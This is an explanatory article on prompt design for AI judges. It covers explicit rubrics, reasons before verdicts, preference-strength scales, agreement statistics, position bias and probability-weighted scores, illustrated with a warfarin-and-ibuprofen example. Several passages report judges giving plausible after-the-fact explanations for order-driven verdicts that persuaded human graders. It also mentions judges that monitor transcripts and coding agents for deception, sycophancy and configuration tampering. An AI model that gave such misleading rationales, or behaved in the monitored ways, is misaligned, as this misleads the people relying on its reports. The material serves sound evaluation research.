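# Rubric design for AI judges: explicit criteria, explanation before the verdict, and preference-strength scales

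## How an AI judge is asked for a grade and how its grades are checked

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare pieces of text, usually the answers of other language models. Researchers also call it an LLM-as-a-judge, an autorater or a grader. Judges became common in 2023, once chatbots were competent at open-ended tasks such as drafting a letter or explaining a law. Such tasks have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 19,500 comparisons of two answers would cost under $7 with a cheap model, while human graders would charge about $82,000 and take 100 days.

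A prompt for an AI judge can ask for just one letter, or it can also list the qualities that matter, require reasons before the grade, ask how strong the preference is and prescribe the form of the reply. Researchers disagree about which of these instructions improve the grades. They also measure improvement in several ways, and which instructions appear to help can depend on the measure.

An early use of AI judges was grading benchmark answers. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, collected answers from six chatbots and had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade them. Developers now compare versions of their own models in the same way. In safety testing, the open-source tool Petri uses one model to simulate a scenario and a judge model to score the transcript for misaligned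 behaviour. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Judges are also used in training, where a wrong grade affects the model itself and not just its benchmark ranking. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run in which a judge checked each response against about seven yes/no requirements, and the resulting score was the reward that training aimed to increase.

### One question, two responses

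Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe. Response A is two sentences long. It warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin and tells the user not to take it unless a doctor agrees. Response B is 300 words long, with headings, a table of doses and a friendly last line, and concludes that the combination is usually fine.

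Response A is right. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* gives the same warning. A Danish study of 51,794 people on blood thinners, publicised by the European Society of Cardiology, found that the risk of internal bleeding was 1.79 times higher among those who also took ibuprofen. A pharmacist would quickly see that A is right, but the pair is harder for an AI judge because every surface feature favours B.

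A bare grading prompt for this pair could be as short as this:

> Which response answers the user's question better? Reply with A or B only. The question and the two responses follow.

A full one might read:

> Compare two responses to a question about medicines on three criteria: (1) accuracy, whether the response agrees with current medical guidance; (2) safety, whether it warns of serious risks and tells the user whom to ask; and (3) clarity, whether a person without medical training could act on it. Accuracy and safety outweigh clarity. Do not reward length or formatting. First explain how the responses compare on each criterion, in two or three sentences. Then choose one verdict: "A significantly better", "A slightly better", "about equal", "B slightly better" or "B significantly better". Return a JSON object with the fields "explanation" and "verdict", in that order. The question and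 the two responses follow.

Everything the judge receives as instruction is the grading prompt. A criterion is one quality or requirement that the judge must check, and the written criteria together make up the rubric. When the judge gives scores instead of choosing a winner, the rubric may also describe what a 2 or a 5 looks like. The full prompt is explanation-first, since it requires reasons before the verdict; a verdict-first prompt reverses the two. "Slightly better" and "significantly better" are preference-strength labels. JSON is a text format that a program can parse, and the program extracts the verdict from it. (A program can also skip the printed label and read the probability that the model gave to each possible label.)

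The prompt that Zheng and colleagues used falls between these two. It lists six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, but defines none of them. The judge has to write a short explanation and then choose A, B or a tie. The prompt has no strength labels, and the only output format it specifies is a letter inside double brackets.

### Scores, comparisons and separate criteria

Both prompts above are pairwise, because the judge compares two responses. In pointwise grading, the judge scores one response at a time, say from 1 to 10. Pointwise grading takes fewer judgments when there are many candidates. Ten responses need ten scores, but they form 45 pairs, which means 90 comparisons if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

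The drawback to this saving is that scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that could give any score from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, and it gave both responses to the same prompt identical scores in 67% of pairs. In the same study, GPT-5 directly compared the responses in 3,662 pairs where the scores had tied although one response was better. It picked a winner 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. A judge's scores and its comparisons can also contradict each other. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of pairs when the answers differed clearly in quality, but on only 42% when one model had written all the answers and they were close in quality.

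A prompt can also ask for one overall grade, which is called holistic grading, or for a grade on each criterion, which is called analytic grading. In holistic grading, the judge decides how much each criterion counts. The full prompt above lists three criteria but is holistic because it asks for one verdict. An analytic version would ask for three verdicts, and the judge might find that B loses on accuracy and safety but wins on clarity. Someone must then decide how to combine the grades, and a plain average could let good formatting make up for dangerous advice. Anthropic's Petri judge is pointwise and analytic. It scores each transcript on its own and gives separate scores for dimensions such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

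Grading each criterion separately also shows where a judge is weak. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three judges check replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Agreement with human graders averaged 0.66 across the judges, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria.

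### Measuring agreement with human graders

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that people preferred. To handle ties, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives a judge 1 point for the right winner, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong winner. A judge with 60 right answers, 30 ties and 10 wrong answers scores 75%, the same as a judge with 75 right, 25 wrong and no ties.

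Other researchers drop ties, which can change the agreement rate considerably. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while experts agreed with each other on 81%. Both figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 gave a different verdict after the responses were swapped. With those votes included, the rates fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4 still agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other, but "over 80% agreement" describes only the clearer cases.

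For scores, researchers often report correlation, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only the ranking. Scores can correlate perfectly without agreeing. If people give five responses 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the judge gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect, but the judge scores every response two points lower. It would still choose the same best response, but with a pass mark of 6 it would fail two responses that people would pass. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first step, and then measures agreement with Cohen's kappa.

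Kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose response A comes from the stronger of two chatbots in all 100 pairs being graded. A human and an AI judge each choose A in 80 pairs, and they agree on 70 of the 100.

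| | Judge chose A | Judge chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose A | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Human chose B | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If two graders each picked A at random 80% of the time, both would pick A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both would pick B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. A judge that always picked A would have agreed with the human more often, on 80 pairs, but its kappa would be zero. The table shows that the judge agreed with the human on only five of the 20 pairs in which the human preferred the weaker chatbot's response. If both graders had split their choices evenly between A and B, the same 70% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.40.

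By one common standard, cited in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), a kappa of 0.60 or higher counts as strong agreement, though the minimum in many texts is 0.80. These thresholds don't transfer well between tasks, because kappa depends on the mix of labels. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used judges to look for rule violations by coding agents. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but −0.01 on tampering with the system's configuration. The agents hardly ever tampered, so chance agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa down to about zero.

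Ties distort kappa comparisons too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and argued that kappa should replace raw agreement as the main figure reported. On Zheng and colleagues' questions, their top judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 85% of human labels but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which their raw figure excludes and their kappa seems to include. Their advice to report kappa is still sound.

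Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two graders and for ordered scales. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, a 7 against an 8 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9.

All of these numbers depend on the items judged. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found raw agreement between AI judges and medical experts of 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. In work it reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts and 0.24 after researchers altered them.

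### Swapping the order

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To detect it, a researcher runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. A judge that prefers the response with the bleeding warning should print A when that response comes first and B when it comes second. If the judge prints A both times, it has picked whichever response came first.

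Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar quality, and showed every pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 did so for 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first response in 75% of cases. The prompt told the judges to avoid position bias, but this instruction alone did not remove it. Zheng and colleagues proposed counting a win only when the judge prefers the same response in both orders, and a tie otherwise. Over a large test set, randomising the order also works, because the bias then affects both sides equally. Wang and colleagues average the outputs from the two orders.

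Newer judges vary widely in how often their verdicts change when the order of the two responses is reversed. Norman and colleagues found that reversal changed 4% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and 19% of Qwen 3 8B's. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) used a harder set of pairs and found that it changed 32% of their smallest judge's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses containing advertisements, and reversal changed 31% of verdicts on average and 24% for the least affected judge.

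Judges also differ in which side they favour. One judge in *OSCAR* (2026) chose the first response in more than 99% of judgements. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second when comparing news summaries. Its choice depended on the order in 908 pairs, and it picked the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. Norman and colleagues, who counted all pairs, measured only a slight lean for the same model on chatbot answers. Little bias on one task is therefore weak evidence of little bias on another. Order also affects pointwise grading. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour certain scores because of where the rubric lists them.

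### Consistency is not agreement

Order swapping, asking a question twice and slightly rewording the prompt all test consistency, meaning how far a judge gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. None of these tests requires human labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency and human agreement as separate questions, and compares a judge with people only after it has passed the consistency check.

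The order makes sense because an inconsistent judge cannot be accurate. If its verdict on the warfarin pair changes when the responses are swapped, one of the two verdicts is wrong. But a consistent judge can still be wrong every time. One that rewards length and formatting will choose response B on every run, whichever response comes first. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, scoring 0.992 out of 1 when they repeated the same questions, but it also had the strongest position bias.

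Human graders also disagree with each other. When Feng and colleagues ran their SAGE consistency tests on 20 graduate students, verdicts differed between the two orders for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. Different students saw the two orders, so the figures mix inconsistency within a person with differences of opinion. Both limit how closely a judge can match human verdicts. Yang and colleagues compared their best judges with agreement between humans on two datasets. On one, the judge reached a kappa of 0.75 and human graders reached 0.92 with each other, so the judge had room to improve. On the other, 200 examples from the *Judge's Verdict* data, the judge's 0.62 exceeded the humans' 0.56. The reported kappa between humans on the full *Judge's Verdict* benchmark is 0.80, so the human baseline depends on which examples are included.

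The value of agreement with human graders also depends on who the graders are. Lay graders might well prefer response B for its thoroughness and tone, and a judge that closely agreed with them would pass bad medical advice. For that pair, the judge should match a pharmacist's label.

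## The case for telling the grader everything

Schools and exam boards had to get many graders to apply one standard long before AI judges existed. If two teachers grade an essay for "quality", one may count spelling mistakes while the other looks at the argument. A rubric is meant to prevent this. *How to Create and Use Rubrics for Formative Assessment and Grading* (Brookhart, 2013) defines a rubric as a set of criteria together with descriptions of the levels of quality.

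People who favour detailed grading prompts, like the full one for the warfarin pair, think AI judges have the same problem and need the same remedy. They expect detailed prompts to improve the grading and make mistakes easier to find.

### What human graders need to be told

People who write rubrics disagree about what quality includes. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses two published rubrics for the same collection of student essays. One tells graders to ignore "conventions", such as spelling and punctuation, while the other gives them a separate score. A well-argued essay full of spelling mistakes could do well under the first and lose marks under the second, and a grader with neither rubric would have to guess whether spelling counts.

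Expert graders still need instructions. The testing company ETS (2010) trains its raters on the rubric for each question because it considers subject knowledge insufficient. Lind Pantzare, in *Interrater reliability without external control*, reports some consensus that closely specified rubrics improve agreement between graders if the rubrics are tested first. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, found that rubrics tend to help graders interpret student work fairly similarly, but called for more rigorous research.

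The evidence from crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, is weaker than its reputation. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) gave 120 workers the same task, extracting information from a picture, with one of eight versions of the instructions. The baseline version broke seven common guidelines for writing instructions, and each of the others followed just one of them. Accuracy was 30 percentage points higher than the baseline when the instructions named the tool to use and 20 points higher when they gave examples. But only 15 workers saw each version, so a difference from the baseline had to reach 32 points to be statistically significant, and none did. Stating the acceptance criteria hardly changed accuracy, but it doubled the length of the instructions, and far fewer workers took the job.

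This experiment can't support the claim that more specific instructions raise accuracy, although Huynh and colleagues cite it as evidence for that. It does suggest that detail might help with steps people often get wrong. Many workers had failed to shorten a web link as requested, and the two most successful versions were the ones that addressed this step. An AI judge may likewise benefit most from instructions about things it would otherwise get wrong. It also won't abandon the job because the prompt is long, although long prompts cost more to run.

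### Without criteria, the judge supplies its own

If the prompt doesn't define "better", the judge's standard comes from its training and from whatever stands out in the pair. It might compare answers to the warfarin question on accuracy, two cover letters on tone, and a third pair on length. Each verdict could be defensible by itself, but if a chatbot wins 60% of the comparisons, nobody can tell what it is better at, and a hospital that wants safe answers can't tell whether safety counted.

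*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, recommends that criteria have four properties. They should be explicit, meaning put into words, and structured, so that the judge knows how they relate. They should also be decomposable into independent parts and verifiable, so that different graders can check each part and get the same result. "Tells the user to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen" is easy to verify. "Is helpful" is also explicit, but it is harder to verify because the judge has to decide what counts as helpful.

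Separate criteria are also supposed to keep the judge's impression of one quality from affecting its scores for others. For example, Response B's friendly tone and neat table might raise its accuracy score. *Autorubric* calls this criterion conflation and uses a separate call to the model for each criterion to reduce it.

Zheng and colleagues' prompt for MT-Bench, their set of 80 questions, was an early and partial version of this approach. In it, they name six qualities, warn against position bias, and tell the judge to ignore the length of the responses and the names of the assistants. The criteria already depended on the task, since a second prompt, for mathematics and reasoning, replaces the six qualities with correctness and helpfulness.

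However, neither prompt ranks its criteria. In the warfarin pair, response A wins on accuracy, while B probably wins on depth and level of detail, which the main prompt also lists. A judge could follow that prompt and choose either response. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined several dimensions of helpfulness in a single measure and largely neglected safety. Chen and colleagues class MT-Bench's approach as holistic, a type of rubric they regard as a precursor to structured criteria.

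One objection is that a capable judge may already have a good standard of its own. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's pairwise verdicts with the winners implied by its pointwise scores. The two agreed 70% of the time, or 97% after excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 has a "relatively stable internal rubric", but both prompts listed the same six qualities, so the result can't show how stable GPT-4 would be without them.

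A better test would give the same pairs to the same judge with and without criteria. If the judge agreed with human graders just as often without them, and its verdicts were no less consistent, the argument for explicit criteria would fail for that judge and task.

### Reasons before the verdict

The argument for explanation-first prompts starts from how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Let $x$ be the prompt with both responses, $e$ the explanation and $v$ the verdict. An explanation-first judge produces them with probability

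$$P(e, v \mid x) = P(e \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, e)$$

and a verdict-first judge with probability

$$P(v, e \mid x) = P(v \mid x)\,P(e \mid x, v).$$

In the second formula, the probability of the verdict, $P(v \mid x)$, doesn't depend on the explanation. Suppose the judge writes that response B overlooks the risk of bleeding. That sentence can steer the judge towards A if it comes before the verdict, but it can't change a verdict of B that the judge has already printed.

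By this reasoning, early prompts often had the order backwards. The developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot released in March 2023, had GPT-4 print two scores from 1 to 10 on the first line and explain them afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, objected that an explanation written afterwards can't support the scores. Their template puts "evaluation evidence" first and the two scores last. The MT-Bench prompt, published a month later by a team that included Vicuna's developers, also puts the explanation first.

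Wang, Li and colleagues tested the change on 80 questions, each answered by Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT. Three of the researchers labelled each pair of answers as a win, tie or loss, and the team treated the majority label as the right answer.

| Judge and method | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, scores first | 52.7% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4, evidence first | 56.5% | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, scores first | 44.4% | 0.06 |
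| ChatGPT, evidence first | 52.6% | 0.23 |
| Average human grader | 71.7% | 0.54 |

Both judges improved, but GPT-4's gain was only about three questions out of 80. The human figure is also inflated, because each researcher's own vote counted towards the majority. GPT-4 reached 62.5% when the researchers averaged its scores over three explanations for each order of the responses, so repetition and order swapping helped more than the evidence-first template.

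An explanation-first prompt doesn't guarantee that the judge reasons before it decides. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys books costing $280 in total. Response A gives the total as $115 and response B as $295. GPT-4 put its verdict letter last, as the prompt required, but began its explanation by saying B was correct. It then added $100, $90 and $90 and got $295. When the researchers asked it the question separately, it answered $280.

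Zheng and colleagues therefore changed what the judge writes before the verdict. On ten math questions, each judged with the responses in both orders, GPT-4 with the standard prompt accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 was told to solve the problem itself before comparing the responses, and to 3 when it solved the problem without seeing the responses and was then given its answer as a reference. The effect is large, though the sample is tiny, and it suggests that an independent solution helps more than a general request for reasons. The later Arena-Hard prompt, which *JudgeBench* (2024) describes, also makes the judge write its own answer first.

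The formulas show only that an explanation written before the verdict can change it. The change could be for the worse, for example if the explanation leads the judge to a mistake. The argument would fail in practice if verdict-first and explanation-first prompts were equally accurate on the same pairs. It is also weaker for a reasoning model, which is trained to produce a long chain of thought before its answer and so has already done some reasoning even if it prints the verdict first.

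### How much better, and whether better at all

If a grader can only choose A or B, a narrow win counts the same as a decisive one. Suppose chatbot X is slightly better on six questions out of ten, and chatbot Y is significantly better on the other four because X's answers to them are dangerous. Counting only wins gives X a 60% win rate. If a slight win earns one point and a significant win two, Y leads by eight points to six. The result depends on the weights chosen, and at 1.5 points for a significant win the two would tie. But wins can be weighted this way only if the grader records how strong each preference is.

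The bare choice also forces the judge to pick a winner when the responses are equally good, so it has to choose on some irrelevant ground. Because of position bias, these choices may not cancel out over many pairs. A tie option avoids this in at least the simplest case. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical. *Autorubric* adds a "cannot assess" verdict for when a response doesn't contain enough information to judge a criterion. This differs from a tie, which means that the judge found the responses about equally good.

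The strength of a judge's preference could also indicate which verdicts to trust. Wang, Li and colleagues found that swapping the order of the responses changed GPT-4's result in 46% of comparisons between Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, but in only 5% of those between Vicuna-13B and the weaker Alpaca-13B. Order strongly affected the results when GPT-4's two scores differed by one point or less, but the results were relatively stable when the scores differed by three or more. Similarly, in Zheng and colleagues' data, agreement with people rose from 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. A slight preference may therefore indicate that a person should check the pair.

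Preference-strength labels are useful only if stronger labels mark more reliable verdicts. If swapping the order of the responses changed "significantly better" verdicts as often as "slightly better" ones, and human graders disputed both equally often, the labels would carry no useful information. They would do harm if choosing among five labels made the judge pick the wrong side more often than choosing between two letters.

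### Finding out why a grade was given

There is also a case for full instructions even if they don't improve the grades. Zheng and colleagues name explainability as one of the two main benefits of AI judges, along with scale. If a judge prints only "B" for the warfarin pair, a developer learns that something went wrong but not what. With a rubric and written reasons, the developer can check whether the rubric left out drug interactions and needs rewriting, or the judge missed the error in response B and perhaps needs replacing with a better one.

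*Autorubric* requires a reason for every verdict and breaks down a judge's errors on each criterion. In a test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash labelled response length correctly 81% of the time. It recognised 70% of replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, which matters to anyone worried that a judge rewards padding.

Written reasons can also persuade people. When a human grader disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the grader GPT-4's judgement. Graders found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. The figures are consistent with that, but also with GPT-4 being good at defending wrong verdicts.

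In one of their own examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first. In one order, it called the first answer more detailed and cited its advice on dress and language. With the order reversed, it called the other answer more detailed and cited its advice on titles and eye contact. Either explanation would look sound to a reader who saw only one of them.

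The audit argument therefore depends on the stated reasons being the ones that affected the verdict. It would be much weaker if verdicts often changed with features that the explanations never mention, or stayed the same when the cited feature was removed. *Autorubric* concedes that explanations from language models are rationalisations after the fact and don't replace human review. The written criteria would still be useful for an audit, because a pharmacist, for example, could read them before grading starts and point out that they don't mention drug interactions.

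## The case for short prompts and for reading the model's probabilities

People who prefer short prompts think a language model needs less instruction than a new human grader, who may not know what the exam board wants. The model has learned from a vast amount of edited and criticised writing, and its developers have usually trained it further on people's preferences between answers. On this view, it can already tell a good answer from a bad one, so the prompt only needs to request a verdict.

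Long instructions might even do harm, because a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and a judge that follows it closely can miss everything else. The full warfarin prompt lists accuracy, safety and clarity. If the user had asked about ibuprofen, a response with sound, clear advice about aspirin could still do well on all three. A judge given the bare prompt is free to notice that the response is about the wrong drug.

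People who favor short prompts often also prefer to read the judge's probabilities rather than rely on its printed verdict or have it describe its doubts in words. A judge computes a probability for every verdict it could give, but a printed "B" looks the same whether B's probability was 51% or 99%. Someone could accept this argument and still write a long rubric.

### How much a detailed rubric adds

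Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about rubrics in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, using eight datasets in which people had scored texts on 34 criteria, from fluency to empathy. With the generic prompt, the judge scored quality from 1 to 5. A second prompt named the criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The full rubric added a definition and a description of each score. The table shows the correlation between each judge's scores and the human scores.

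| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.054 from the name of the criterion and 0.001 from the rest of the rubric. Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the name alone, and only the two smallest judges gained much from it. The researchers put the overall benefit of more detailed rubrics at no more than 4%.

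Naming the criterion unsurprisingly helped, because each human score was for a single criterion and the generic prompt didn't specify which one. The experiment therefore supports a short prompt that names what matters, which the bare warfarin prompt doesn't do.

The full rubric helped more when the criteria were unusual. On two collections of stories, where people had scored qualities such as surprise, the average correlation rose from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. On a set of reasoning problems it rose from 0.349 to 0.392. A hospital's own rule about when to send a user to a doctor is probably more like these criteria than like fluency. Even GPT-4 Turbo's correlation of 0.469 is modest, so its built-in standard of quality differed somewhat from the graders'.

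Murugadoss and colleagues also tested scoring text without a prompt. They measured each text's perplexity, which is low when the model was likely to produce those words. For writing-quality criteria, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. But Llama 3 8B's perplexity had a correlation of 0.007 with human scores for whether a chatbot's reply properly used the supplied facts. Perplexity tends to be lower for fluent text, such as response B in the warfarin pair.

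In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, using prompts of 45 to 301 tokens. With more detailed instructions, the weaker judges agreed less with people, while the three best, including GPT-4 Turbo, improved only slightly. Murugadoss and colleagues found the reverse for their smallest judges, so a judge's size doesn't determine how much detail it needs. The trivia task also needed little clarification from a rubric, because the judges had reference answers and individual human graders matched the majority label 98.5% of the time.

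Results from newer judges give the short-prompt view some support. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used a panel of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They identified the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite those parts more clearly. On news summaries, agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by 0.069, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither measure clearly improved.

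But the editing model had no human labels to show what the experts meant, so a rubric that the experts clarified themselves might do better. Han and Kim also tried the official grading prompt of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, which requires an explanation before the verdict. It matched physicians' verdicts less well than any of the other five prompts they tested, though it also differs from those prompts in other ways.

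*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) recommends prompts with minimal detail, because longer prompts made judges stricter in its tests but hardly changed their accuracy.

### The judgement distribution

When a judge is about to give its verdict, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probabilities of the verdict tokens form the judgement distribution. Several tokens can stand for the same verdict, such as "A" with and without a space before it, and some probability goes to tokens that aren't verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities for each verdict and divides by the total for all verdicts. If the tokens for A total 0.60 and those for B total 0.30, the judge's probability for A is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67.

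The usual way to get a verdict is to take the most probable one, which is the mode of the distribution. For numerical scores a program can instead compute the mean, weighting each score by its probability:

$$\text{mean score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a judge scores two responses from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives a probability of 0.45 to a score of 3 and 0.55 to a score of 4. For the second, it gives 0.6 to a 4 and 0.4 to a 5. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the printed scores tie. But the means are 3.55 and 4.4, which show a clear preference for the second response. If the program drew one score at random from each distribution, the second response would score higher 67% of the time and tie the other 33%.

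The mean also doesn't show how spread out the probabilities are. A response with equal chances of a 1 and a 5 has a mean of 3, the same as a response that is certain to get a 3. The difference matters for medical advice, where the first response might be dangerous. Wang and colleagues tried a risk-averse score, which lowers the mean according to how far the distribution extends below it. The first response would drop to about 1.6, and the second would stay at 3. This change raised accuracy on their data by less than one percentage point.

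In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made early use of the probability-weighted score. They had noticed that one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated a judge's scores, and that judges gave whole numbers even when told to use decimals. Both habits produce ties. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so they sampled 20 scores for each text and averaged them. This gives a fair estimate, though for the first response in the example above, a 20-sample average would typically miss the true mean by about 0.11.

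On a set of news summaries, weighting scores by their probability raised the Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to how their Kendall measure treats ties, which raises the correlation for a judge that produces many of them.

However, G-Eval's prompt defines the criterion and adds a list of evaluation steps that the model wrote beforehand, so it is not short. For summaries, the judge then outputs only a score. Removing the steps lowered GPT-4's correlation from 0.514 to 0.500, about as much as removing the probabilities did.

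### Mean against mode

Wang and colleagues compared the mean and the mode on a larger scale. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which is fine-tuned for grading. They used 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench, which covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. They also used 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human graders were unanimous. The judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9, scored both responses in one prompt, or just chose the better one. They did this both with and without writing a brief explanation first.

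The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, counting the four RewardBench categories separately. The table shows overall RewardBench accuracy when judges scored each response separately.

| Judge | Mode, with explanation | Mode, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
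| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Ties explain nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode. Without explanations, Llama-3.1-8B's modes tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the right response on 69% of those pairs. A tie earns half credit, so breaking these ties should add 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 7.1. Switching GPT-4o to a finer scale, where it could give any score from 1 to 99, slightly increased the share of pairs on which its modes tied.

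Using the mean therefore helps less where ties are rare or harmless. Every RewardBench pair has a labelled winner, so a tie is never fully correct, but a developer might accept a tie between two close responses. Using the mean added less than half a point on RewardBench when GPT-4o scored both responses in one prompt.

Probabilities also help with position bias. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The printed verdicts are A and then B, which cancel out. The average probability for A is 0.65, so the judge leans towards A once the effect of order is removed. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer A, B or tie, combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. (In a separate comparison of preference scales, a plain choice between A and B did best overall.)

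### What an explanation does to the distribution

The same experiments produced evidence against explanation-first prompts. When judges gave scores and Wang and colleagues used the mean, leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases. In the table above, leaving it out raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 points with the mode. Most of the gain came from the small judges. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 0.6 points with the mean and fell by 1.1 with the mode.

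Wang and colleagues think that the explanation commits the judge too early. An explanation-first judge might write many different explanations, and its overall probability for a verdict is an average over all of them:

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, e)$$

Suppose a judge model has a 70% chance of writing an explanation that leads firmly to A and a 30% chance of writing one that leads firmly to B. Its overall probability for A is 0.7, but the probability read after any one explanation will be close to 1 or 0, which hides this uncertainty.

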